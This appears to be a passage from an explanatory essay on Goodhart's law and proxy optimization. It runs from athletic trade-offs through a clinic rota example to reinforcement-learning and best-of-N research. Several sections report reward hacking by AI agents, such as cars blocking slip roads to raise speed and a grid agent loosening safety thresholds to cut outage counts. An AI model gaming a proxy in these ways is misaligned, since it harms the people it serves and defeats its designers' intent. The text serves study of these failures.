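The two biologists also argued that researchers should remove only differences in *extrinsic quality*, which comes from an athlete's circumstances, such as training, diet and illness. They would keep differences in *intrinsic quality*, which comes from the body itself, because these are part of how bodies work. For example, some people may have muscles that respond unusually well to every kind of training, and so be better at both sprinting and endurance than others who train just as hard.

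Suppose a trait M, such as the share of slow muscle fibres, raises endurance and lowers sprinting speed, while a quality Q raises both. All variables are scaled to have variance 1. A one-unit rise in M changes endurance by +0.4 and sprinting speed by −0.4, and a one-unit rise in Q raises each by 0.7. If M and Q are independent, the correlation between endurance and sprinting speed is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.33. If Q is training, the positive correlation masks the trade-off in the body. If Q is an inherited trait, +0.33 correctly describes how athletes' bodies differ, and adjusting for Q would remove part of what physiologists want to discover.

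We cannot tell these cases apart from competition results alone. When the biologists simulated athletes with no single quality affecting every event, the weights on the first principal component still all had the same sign, as if such a quality existed.

Their argument is convincing for someone who wants to know how bodies vary. A decathlete deciding how to train has a different problem, because athletes can't change their inherited traits, just as the clinic couldn't change its 100 paid hours. Whatever Q is, shifting M by half a unit improves this athlete's endurance by 0.2 and worsens their sprinting by 0.2. Athletes with higher intrinsic quality have a larger feasible set, while poor training keeps an athlete from reaching the edge of their own set. To learn what one athlete must give up, we have to hold both intrinsic quality and the quality of training fixed.

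Studying only elite athletes, who all train hard, should remove much of the extrinsic variation. The two biologists suggest that the positive correlations remaining among such athletes may therefore reflect how bodies work. But restricting the sample to the elite also selects on total score, and this lowers the correlation, as does removing extrinsic variation. A negative correlation at the top could therefore reflect either a real trade-off that extrinsic variation had hidden or the effect of selection, known as Berkson's paradox.

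### Comparing athletes with themselves

Many athletes compete repeatedly, so researchers can separate an athlete's average result in each event from how far each individual result falls above or below that average. The correlation *among* athletes uses the averages. The correlation *within* athletes uses the deviations from them, and can show, for example, whether people throw worse than usual on days when they run better than usual. Lasting differences in talent or training affect the averages but not the deviations.

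Careau and Wilson (2017), in *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'*, separated differences among athletes from variation within each athlete, using results from 1,369 elite athletes in 6,418 decathlons and heptathlons. After allowing for age, experience and wind, they found strong trade-offs between throwing, jumping and running when comparing different athletes. The separation stops one day's good or bad form from distorting this comparison, but each athlete's average still includes the effects of lasting differences in training and build, and the athletes are still in the data because they scored well overall.

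Selection matters more in the decathlon than the table suggests for ten events. Throwers tend to be good at several throws and runners at several runs, so the decathlon works partly like a contest with three events. If three equally important groups of events were unrelated, keeping the top 5 per cent of athletes by total score would give a correlation of −0.40 between any two groups.

Careau and Wilson also found a trade-off between throwing and running as athletes aged. The review *Performance and Health in Combined Events* reports that, in their data, throws improved with age while runs and jumps got worse. Fixed differences in talent cannot explain a change over one person's career. But practice could improve the throws while ageing slows the legs, without either change causing the other. Berkson's paradox may also apply again, because athletes who get worse at everything tend to stop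 competing, which leaves those whose throwing improved enough to make up for their running.

Comparing athletes with themselves does not remove temporary differences in quality either. Calsbeek and Careau (2019), in *Survival of the Fastest*, studied 149,291 results by 110,134 people in Ironman triathlons, where competitors swim 3.8 kilometres, cycle 180 and run 42.2. Across finishers of all speeds, performances in the three disciplines were positively correlated both among and within athletes. Better weather or more recent training can improve the same athlete's performance in all three disciplines from one race to another.

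When triathlon results were grouped into one-hour bands of finishing time, running conflicted with both swimming and cycling in most bands, but not among the fastest finishers. The study concluded that only the most elite triathletes escape the trade-offs. We would expect the reverse if trade-offs appear close to the limits of performance.

The grouping alone could produce this pattern, because competitors in the same group have similar total times. If we consider only cycling and running, and their total time is spread evenly across an hour, the total has a standard deviation of about 17 minutes. If the difference between the two times also has a standard deviation of 17 minutes, the formula for T and D gives a correlation of zero between cycling and running times. If the difference has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the correlation is −0.68. Slower competitors probably differ more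 in how they divide their time, since some walk much of the marathon, so the same one-hour band would produce a stronger negative correlation among them.

### Holding the other events fixed

Nguyen and colleagues predicted each result in a decathlon from the athlete's age, an estimate of his underlying level in that event, and his results in the events before it. The 1,500 metres comes last, so their model for it controls for the other nine events. In that model, a faster 100 metres goes with a slower 1,500 metres, even though the two have a raw correlation of +0.10.

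The 400 metres may explain much of this reversal. It requires both speed and endurance, and in the same data it correlates at 0.66 with the 100 metres and 0.46 with the 1,500 metres. If two athletes run the same time over 400 metres and one is the faster sprinter, the other probably has more endurance. Holding only the 400 metres fixed changes the correlation between the 100 and 1,500 metres from +0.10 to −0.31. Such an adjustment would produce a negative correlation even if speed and endurance were unrelated, so Berkson's paradox can arise without excluding any athletes.

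Nguyen and colleagues warn that their coefficients may not be causal, and that specialists who are weak in most events are unlikely to appear in their data. They also simulated athletes' careers to see who might score 9,200 points, which would be a world record. An athlete at the 95th percentile in every event almost always reached that score at least once, while one at the 80th percentile almost never did. But the researchers chose these combinations of skills themselves, and their model estimates skill in each event separately, so the simulations don't test whether a human body could have all those skills at once.

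### Changing the training

Neither a negative correlation among the best performers nor a positive one among ordinary performers shows whether a constraint exists. An experiment could distinguish a constraint from a selection effect, just as adding chicks to a nest revealed a cost that comparisons between birds had not shown. Researchers could randomly assign some well-trained athletes to replace part of their sprint training with endurance work while the rest continued as before. Because the assignment is random, neither talent nor selection into the sample could produce a systematic difference between the groups, provided that the researchers also measured athletes who dropped out of competition.

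If the first group became better at endurance and worse at sprinting, the cause could be either the lost sprint training or the effect of endurance work on the body. A third group could keep all its sprint training and add the endurance work. If its members also sprinted more slowly, even after recovering from the extra training, lost sprint training could not be the reason. Repeating the experiment with less well-trained athletes would show whether the conflict between endurance and sprinting is weaker when athletes have more room to improve.

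Few Olympic athletes would agree to have their training assigned at random, and the two biologists who studied college decathletes thought that fully controlling extrinsic quality was possible only with laboratory animals. Researchers who have only competition records can still simulate athletes who face no trade-off, apply the same selection and statistical adjustments to them, and check whether the correlation is more negative in the real data than in the simulation.

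## If improving a proxy helps at first, will it go on helping?

When an athlete replaces sprint sessions with endurance work, or a clinic changes its rota, the balance between the things it does well can shift. Tracking one athlete or clinic over time removes the differences in talent and funding that distort comparisons between different ones. But the early changes can still mislead, because while there is slack to use up, one result can improve without making another worse, even if the two trade off later.

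### One clinic's path

The clinic described earlier has 100 paid hours. It spends 20 with patients and 30 on follow-up, and wastes the other 50. Suppose an hour of follow-up is worth twice as much as an hour with patients, so true value is m + 2u, which starts at 80. The health authority still counts only m.

First the manager repairs the booking system, and the recovered hours go to both jobs in proportion to what each already gets. The clinic moves in a straight line from (20, 30) to (40, 60), which is on the frontier, and true value doubles to 160. If the authority then presses for more hours with patients, those hours have to come from follow-up. The clinic moves along the frontier to (100, 0), and true value falls to 100.

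At the frontier, the correlation between m and u switches from +1 to −1, and so does the correlation between the proxy and true value. Someone who observed only the first stage would have seen the proxy and true value always rise together. Someone who compared only the start with the end would also approve, because true value rose from 80 to 100, although the clinic lost 60 of the 80 points it had gained.

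A manager who cares only about the authority's count can raise m fastest by giving all the recovered hours to patients. Always moving in the direction that raises the score fastest is called *steepest ascent*. Follow-up stays at 30 hours until the clinic reaches (70, 30). With no spare hours left, the path then turns and follows the frontier to (100, 0). Whether the turn does harm depends on what people want from the clinic.

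| Position (m, u) | True value if m + 2u | True value if 2m + u | True value if m × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 30), the start | 80 | 70 | 600 |
| (70, 30), on reaching the frontier | 130 | 170 | 2,100 |
| (100, 0), the highest m | 100 | 200 | 0 |

If true value is 2m + u, it never falls, because moving an hour from follow-up to patients loses one point and gains two. If true value is m × u, it eventually falls to zero. Yet in all three versions, true value rises steadily until the clinic runs out of waste.

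### The angle between proxy and true value

On the clinic's graph, the proxy m points straight to the right. If true value is m + 2u, it points one step right for every two steps up, at about 63 degrees to the proxy. If true value is 2m + u, the angle is about 27 degrees. The frontier's *normal*, the direction pointing outward at a right angle to it, is at 45 degrees here because each hour given to one job is an hour taken from the other.

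After the turn, true value falls if its direction makes a larger angle with the proxy's than the frontier's normal does, on the same side. For this clinic, the threshold is 45 degrees. Moving along the frontier therefore does harm if an hour of follow-up is worth more than the hour with patients that replaces it.

A different frontier would have a different threshold. Suppose new software lets one staff hour do ten hours' worth of follow-up, so that the limit becomes m + u/10 ≤ 100. The frontier's normal is now within 6 degrees of the proxy. With true value 2m + u, which was safe before, steepest ascent takes the clinic from (20, 30) to (97, 30) and then to (100, 0). True value rises from 70 to 224, then falls to 200, because the last three hours with patients displace 30 hours' worth of follow-up.

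*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more extreme case. An agent waits in an ordinary state until it gets a chance to move on. It then passes through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point, reaches a goal with a large reward, and goes back to waiting. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the goal is worth 20 points. Each round then averages 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

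Suppose the designer's score gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because getting there is a sign of progress. An agent that stays there forever scores 1 point per step, compared with 0.21 for completing rounds. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The score and the true reward are only about 5 degrees apart. But the agent can't visit the goal often, so the feasible set is nearly flat, and this small angle is enough to put them on opposite sides of the normal.

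### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain what happens when an AI agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states, takes an action and receives a reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the rule may involve chance.

For each policy, we can list how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. This list is a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies form a *convex polytope*, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state. The clinic's triangle is a two-dimensional polytope.

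A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space, just as m + 2u is a direction on the clinic's graph. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, after removing any part of either that no policy can affect. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

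Suppose the agent starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction of the proxy. For each unit of distance, the true reward changes in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is positive for any angle below 90 degrees. The true reward is therefore certain to improve at first, even if the angle is 85 degrees and the proxy has almost nothing to do with what people want. So early improvement is rather weak evidence that a proxy is good.

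Eventually the path meets a face of the polytope. The agent can't go through it, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. The true reward may then keep rising or start to fall. It can fall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the normal of that face.

A polytope with many faces may force many turns, each of which could start a fall in true reward. Later turns are also more dangerous. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance because the agent is moving less directly towards it. In the clinic, the rate drops from 1 to 0.71 when the path turns at the frontier. A slower rate means the face's normal is closer to the proxy, so a smaller angle between proxy and true reward is enough to cause harm.

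Real training only roughly follows steepest ascent, and an optimizer that generates many options and keeps the best doesn't follow a path. But the account explains how a proxy can be reliable for a long time and then fail without any change in the proxy or in what people want.

### How often the true reward falls

To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, including grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees and sets of states with random connections. In each environment they drew two random reward functions and treated the first as the true reward. They made ten proxies by mixing increasing amounts of the second into the first, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward.

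The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Even with proxies made partly at random, raising the proxy as far as possible usually did not undo earlier gains.

The 19.3 per cent figure includes any fall, however small, and large falls were much rarer than small ones. It also depends on which environments and proxies the researchers chose to include. Designers of real systems don't draw their proxies at random, and an agent in a small grid has few chances to cheat. So we can't infer from this figure how often proxies fail in hospitals or commercial AI systems.

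In further experiments, proxies at larger angles to the true reward led to larger falls (correlation 0.29), and proxies at smaller angles reached their peak later (0.34). A better proxy tends to give a longer run of success before any fall, so a manager with a long record of improvement can't tell from the record alone whether the proxy is safe or just good enough to delay the fall. The number of states in the environment made no detectable difference.

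### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues also worked out when an optimizer should stop if nobody can measure the true reward. Suppose the clinic's manager doesn't know the direction of true value, but is sure it is within some angle θ of the proxy. A proposed change to the rota is at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case, true value is tilted away from the proxy on the opposite side from the change, so the angle between the change and true value is φ + θ. The change can't do harm if this total is no more than 90 degrees.

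The proxy gain per unit of distance must be at least sin θ times the gain from moving straight towards the proxy. The proxy gain per unit never increases along a path of steepest ascent, so the manager can stop the first time it falls below this threshold.

In the clinic, the first stretch runs in the proxy's direction, so φ is zero and the change is safe for any θ up to 90 degrees. Along the frontier φ is 45 degrees, so the manager should continue only if θ is at most 45 degrees. Suppose the manager knows θ. If true value is m + 2u, θ is 63 degrees, so the clinic stops at (70, 30), where true value is 130, rather than going on to (100, 0), where it is 100. If true value is 2m + u, θ is 27 degrees, so the clinic goes on to (100, 0) and reaches 200.

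Stopping prevents the fall but doesn't produce the best mix. With true value m + 2u, the clinic could have reached 160 by sharing the recovered hours, or 200 by giving all its time to follow-up. Stopping also loses value when the proxy is better than the manager can be sure of. Suppose true value is 2m + u, but the manager knows only that the angle is at most 63 degrees. The clinic then stops at 170 instead of reaching 200, a loss of 15 per cent.

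In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it also lost some of the true reward, from an average of 10 per cent in environments with random connections to 44 per cent in grids with a cliff edge. Individual results varied a lot. With random connections, half the runs lost almost nothing, while a quarter lost more than about 14 per cent. The true reward would have fallen in only about one case in five, so most of the loss came from runs where there was no fall to prevent.

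### What an early correlation leaves out

The rule needs an upper limit on θ, and we can't get one from the clinic's early record. Follow-up stayed at 30 while hours with patients rose from 20 to 70, so the record doesn't show what follow-up is worth. Over this stretch, m correlates perfectly with m + 2u, 2m + u and even m + 100u. The improvement shows only that θ is below 90 degrees, and a manager who knew only that would have to stop at the first turn.

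Comparing clinics can give an estimate of the angle, but it may be badly wrong. If clinics differed equally in every direction on the graph, the correlation between m and true value would equal the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.45 when true value is m + 2u. But the three wasteful clinics at (20, 30), (30, 40) and (40, 55) differ almost entirely in slack, and across them m and m + 2u have a correlation of 0.997. Someone who treated this as a cosine would estimate the angle at about 5 degrees instead of 63, and following the stopping rule would then take the clinic all the way to (100, 0).

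Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or by asking experts to judge the true reward directly. If the estimate is too low, the agent may do as badly as it would with no rule. They also describe a version in which the optimizer starts with a loose limit, pauses whenever the rule requires it, and continues only after getting better information about the true reward. The clinic's manager, for example, could pause at (70, 30) and find out how much patients benefit from follow-up calls before moving more hours.

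A correlation does support a weaker guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking starts from an ordinary "base" policy, proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy. The correlation between proxy and true reward is r, and χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from those of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

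The guarantee applies only if the new policy takes only actions that the base policy sometimes took. If the three wasteful clinics are all we have seen, the guarantee covers only mixtures of what they already do. It doesn't cover a clinic at (100, 0), however close the correlation is to 1.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the self-driving cars raised average speed by blocking the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever cause. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from ordinary driving, it rose to about −1,150, close to the −930 reached by cars trained on the true reward. Such a penalty can work, but the researchers reported the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't see the true reward would find it harder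 to choose one.

In their 2026 work on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result in favour of restraint. One of their examples is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent can reduce the count by loosening the thresholds, at the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

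Under a theorem called "Goldilocks' Law", even if designers can convey very little about what they want, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimization does better than the best policy chosen with no information. The theorem requires a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some of the policies that look equally good in advance must turn out better than others. The proof establishes that a useful amount of optimization exists, but not how to recognize it from early results.

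### When the proxy leaves out a good

The clinic's proxy leaves out follow-up completely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this kind of proxy in general and proved that, under certain assumptions, full optimization drives every omitted good to its lowest possible level. They assume that:

- true value rises with every good, and the proxy rises with every good it includes;
- the limit on what is feasible is a function that also rises with every good, so reducing one good always frees resources for another;
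- each good has a lowest possible level;
- the optimizer eventually reaches the highest attainable proxy score and settles at one point.

Suppose the optimizer settled at a point where some omitted good was above its minimum. It could reduce that good slightly and use the freed resources to increase a good in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the optimizer had not reached the highest score. This is why follow-up in the clinic ends at zero.

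Low levels of the omitted goods aren't necessarily disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a second theorem. It assumes that, if there were no limit on how low each good could fall, moving far enough in any direction would lead to an outcome that is infeasible or worse than any chosen standard. Under that assumption, fully optimizing any such proxy can push true value below any level, provided an omitted good can fall far enough.

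Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that an omitted good may not be able to fall that far. Follow-up can't go below zero hours, and with true value m + 2u the clinic ends at 100, better than its starting value of 80. Neth also objects that the second theorem excludes any true value with a lower bound, although proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

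He proposes two simpler conditions. The first is that some omitted good is above its minimum in every one of the best attainable states. Fully optimizing the proxy must then miss all of those states. This condition holds for m + 2u, which is highest at (0, 100), but not for 2m + u, which is highest at (100, 0). The second, stricter condition is that some omitted good is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. Full optimization then makes things worse than they were at the start.

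With true value m + 2u, no state without follow-up is worth more than 100. The stricter condition fails for the clinic at (20, 30), which is worth 80, but holds for a clinic at (40, 60), which is worth 160. Pushing the proxy to the same end therefore improves the wasteful clinic and harms the well-run one. An authority that tested its target on wasteful clinics could easily conclude that the target was safe for all clinics.

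These results describe what happens once the proxy is fully optimized. While slack remains, the optimizer can still raise its score without reducing the goods the proxy omits. A clinic that always stops short of the frontier may never have to cut follow-up.

Technical complementarity violates a different assumption. In the earlier example, where every nine hours with patients required an hour of cleaning, cutting the cleaning below ten hours doesn't free any time for patients. Full optimization therefore keeps those ten hours, even though the authority doesn't count them. Goods that only make each other more valuable aren't protected in this way, as the fall to zero in the m × u column shows.

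### Counting everything, or changing what counts

Adding the missing goods to the proxy is not enough if their weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that rise with every good people care about but trade the goods off differently than people do. Its example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and values the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, the system might buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely.

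They prove that when the feasible set is bounded, such a proxy always leads to the frontier, but that for any point on the frontier, including the worst, some proxy of this kind leads there. Suppose the health authority scores the clinic by 2m + u when true value is m + 2u. Steepest ascent takes the clinic from (20, 30) to about (53, 47) and then to (100, 0), so true value rises from 80 to about 147 and then falls to 100. Counting both goods gives a better result than counting patients alone when the clinic first reaches the frontier, but the same result at the end. The theorem doesn't show how often designers choose bad weights.

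Another option is to change the proxy as the clinic changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a good's *sensitivity* as the value added by a little more of it, divided by the resources that takes. If true value is m × u, a clinic at (95, 5) has a sensitivity of 95 for follow-up and 5 for hours with patients. The authority should reward follow-up until the two sensitivities are equal, at (50, 50), and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in a proxy made of the most sensitive goods also raise true value, as long as the optimizer doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to update the proxy.

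As Neth objects, this requires measuring every good and knowing what it is worth, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. His less demanding suggestion is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse and look for a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since true value might fall from the first step. It also depends on noticing the fall in time. If missed follow-up calls take a year to show up as worse health, the clinic could be at (100, 0) before anyone sees a reason to stop.

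## Does a high correlation across ordinary options hold for the extreme ones?

A manager who changes a rota step by step can stop when care seems to be getting worse, but an optimizer that generates many complete options and keeps the highest scorer gives the manager no such chance. Scheduling software might produce 10,000 timetables for a clinic and show the manager only the top one. AI developers do something similar in *best-of-N* sampling, where a language model writes N answers to a question and a second model, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest.

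Let G be an option's true value, M its proxy score and ξ the discrepancy, so that M = G + ξ. Suppose M and G are highly correlated across ordinary options. The optimizer doesn't pick an ordinary option, so can we infer anything about its choice from that correlation?

### Why the tallest players are not the best

Height helps in basketball, but the best players are not the tallest. Gregory Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, points out that this pattern is very common. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time. Perhaps very tall players are less agile, and players who perfect their serve neglect the rest of their game. Lewis thinks such hidden trade-offs are common, but shows that the pattern would occur even without them.

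In his example, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 people are 3 above. The most conscientious of the 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3.0. Their totals for the two traits are 5.5 and 6.0, so the richest person probably comes from the larger, less intelligent group.

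On average, though, the 10 score a total of 4 and the 500 only 3. Someone who knew only people's intelligence and wanted to pick a rich person should still choose one of the 10. Lewis says the same of charities. The one with the highest estimated impact probably isn't the best, but it is still the best choice given the estimates.

### Tail independence

Statisticians measure how well two variables agree at the extremes by their *tail dependence*, the probability that one is in its top fraction, given that the other is in its own, as that fraction shrinks towards zero. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) gives the tail dependence of two jointly normal variables as zero for any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.95, about 67 per cent of the options in the top 1 per cent by proxy are also in the top 1 per cent by true value. For the top one in a million, the overlap is about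 43 per cent.

*Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* notes that this *tail independence*, a limit of zero, doesn't make the variables fully independent in the tail. If they were, the overlap for the top one in a million would be one in a million, not 43 per cent.

True value also keeps rising with stronger selection. If M and G are jointly normal and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, an option's expected true value is its proxy score multiplied by the correlation. (Lewis mistakenly multiplies by the square of the correlation.) The highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24, so with a correlation of 0.95 the expected true value of that option is about 3.1. The highest of 10,000 scores averages 3.85, which gives about 3.7.

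A high correlation across ordinary options predicts the extreme ones if the variables are jointly normal, because the averages, standard deviations and correlation then fully determine how the variables are related. Other distributions can have the same correlation but very different extremes. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* treats correlation as an adequate measure of dependence only for normal distributions and others with similar elliptical contours, and for events of moderate size.

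### One scoring error in a thousand

Suppose true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals true value exactly, except that one option in 1,000, chosen at random, gets 10 extra points by mistake. The discrepancy has a variance of 0.001 × 0.999 × 10², or about 0.1, so

correlation of M and G = 1/√(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.95.

Now an optimizer takes the highest scorer from n options. Let K be the number of options with a scoring error, and let mₖ be the average value of the highest of k standard normal draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates these values and gives formulas for larger numbers. If K is zero, the winner is the best option of all and averages mₙ. Otherwise, 10 points are enough to put every error ahead of all the accurate scores, so the winner is the best of the K errors. Its expected true value is

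P(K = 0)mₙ + P(K = 1)m₁ + P(K = 2)m₂ + …

For 1,000 options, the chance of no error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.368, and m₁₀₀₀ is 3.24, so the first term is 1.19. The second term is zero because a single option chosen at random has an average true value of zero. The remaining terms add 0.18, for a total of 1.37. The last column below shows the result if the errors were normally distributed with the same correlation.

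| Options | Chance that none has the error | True value of top scorer, rare errors | True value of top scorer, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.37 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1.50 | 3.67 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 options, true value dips to about 0.9 before it recovers. With 10,000 options there are about ten errors, so the optimizer is in effect choosing the best of ten options. It would need about 100,000 options to reach a true value of 2.5, which is the average for the best of 100 options when the scores are accurate.

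With only ten options, the proxy with rare errors does slightly better than the one with normal errors, so someone who tested both on small searches would choose the one that fails in large searches.

The errors barely lower the correlation, because their effect on it depends on their frequency multiplied by the square of their size, but they affect any search long enough to find one. If one option in 100,000 had the error, the correlation would be 0.9995, yet the highest-scoring of a million options would almost always have the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a language model has three possible outputs. The model produces the worst one only 2 per cent of the time, but that output gets the highest score. Training the model to raise its score makes it produce that output more often.

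### Regressional and extremal failures

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail. In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. This occurs with any imperfect proxy. In the table's last column, the top scorer among 1,000 options is worth 3.09 on average, about 5 per cent less than the best option, which averages 3.24.

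In *extremal Goodhart*, selection leads to a region where the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, whose relationship with height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. In the example of rare errors, true value equals the score up to about 5, but above about 6 it is 10 points lower than the score. An option that scores 8 therefore has a true value of about −2, which is far worse than average.

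*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes regressional Goodhart as the easier kind because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. A manager who knew how large and how common the scoring errors were could use the theorem to work out that almost any score above 6 contains an error. She would then ignore the options with those scores and take the best of the rest. With 1,000 options to choose from, her choice would be worth about 3.2.

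A manager who had never seen an error could not make this correction. A record of 1,000 past options has a 37 per cent chance of containing no option with the error, in which case the recorded correlation is exactly 1. The same proxy can therefore cause either an ordinary statistical problem or a complete surprise, depending on whether the manager has seen an error before.

### Light and heavy tails

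El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of optimizing a proxy depends on how likely large errors are. If the errors have a *light tail*, as in a normal distribution, the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially as its size grows. In a *heavy tail* it falls more slowly. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a constant.

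El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also consider what happens to true value as selection gets stricter, and define four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation among top scorers | Expected true value |
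|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

Normally distributed errors that are independent of true value are benign, because true value keeps rising among the extreme options even though the correlation weakens. If the overall correlation is 0.95, it falls to about 0.69 in the top 1 per cent and about 0.5 in the top one in a million, for the same reason that keeping the top 5 per cent of athletes lowered the correlation between events.

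Now suppose true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors have an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. The correlation between score and true value is about 0.94. Options that score above 1 are the top 10 per cent, and their expected true value is 0.9. Raising the threshold further doesn't change this figure, so further selection neither helps nor harms. This case is weak under both definitions.

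If the errors follow a power law instead, expected true value rises at first and then falls back to the average of all options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain this with a property of power laws. Among errors above a given size, the average excess over that size is proportional to it. An option with low true value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so it tends to overshoot by more. In one of their cases, options that score above 10 have an average score of 16.7 if their true value is 0 and 16.0 if it is 1. The correlation among top scorers is therefore negative, which makes the effect strong by the 2024 definition. It is weak by the 2025 definition because true value returns to the average, not the minimum.

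If true value and the error in the score both follow power laws, and true value has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1. A very high score then probably belongs to an option that really is exceptional.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for how selective to be. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share it allows is the top 49 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from the power-law case and is far too strict for normally distributed errors, where even the top one in a million is a good choice.

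The method of optimization matters too. Developers often train a language model to get higher scores while penalizing it for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, a model trained this way can get arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original. The penalty doesn't prevent this because a tiny increase in the probability of an output with an enormous score greatly raises the average score but barely changes the model's behaviour. For best-of-N, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the average score grows at most as fast as a power of the logarithm of N, even for some tails heavier than exponential. That rules out this extreme failure but doesn't guarantee that true value rises.

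### When bad options have the largest errors

So far, errors have been independent of true value, so at worst strong optimization lost its gains. If bad options tend to have larger errors, strong optimization can do worse than picking at random.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which true value is never negative and averages 1, and very large errors occur mostly when true value is close to zero. In one version, the overall correlation between proxy and true value is +0.65, but among the roughly one in 27,000 options with a proxy score above 30, true value averages only 0.00004. This is a strong effect by either definition. With lighter-tailed errors in the same example, true value approaches zero even faster as the score rises, so tail heaviness is not always the most important factor.

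El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that an even worse case is possible. In their example, the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but they have a heavier tail when true value is lower. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit. Checking that a proxy is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad options is therefore not enough to rule out this failure.

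Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if M and G are jointly normal, true value rises with selection despite dependence, as long as true value varies more than the error. But each error can be normal without the joint distribution being normal. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if normal errors vary most for options of low true value, best-of-N can end up worse than random selection.

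Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when such a reversal happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose correct answers get a higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With a few answers to choose from, the higher average matters more, and the top scorer is usually correct. With many, the greater spread matters more, and the top scorer is usually wrong. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

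n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Let the means differ by 1 and σ_c be 1. If σ_w is 1.5, the formula gives about 7 answers. If σ_w is 1.2, it gives about 270,000. A small mistake in estimating the spread therefore makes an enormous difference to how far the proxy seems safe.

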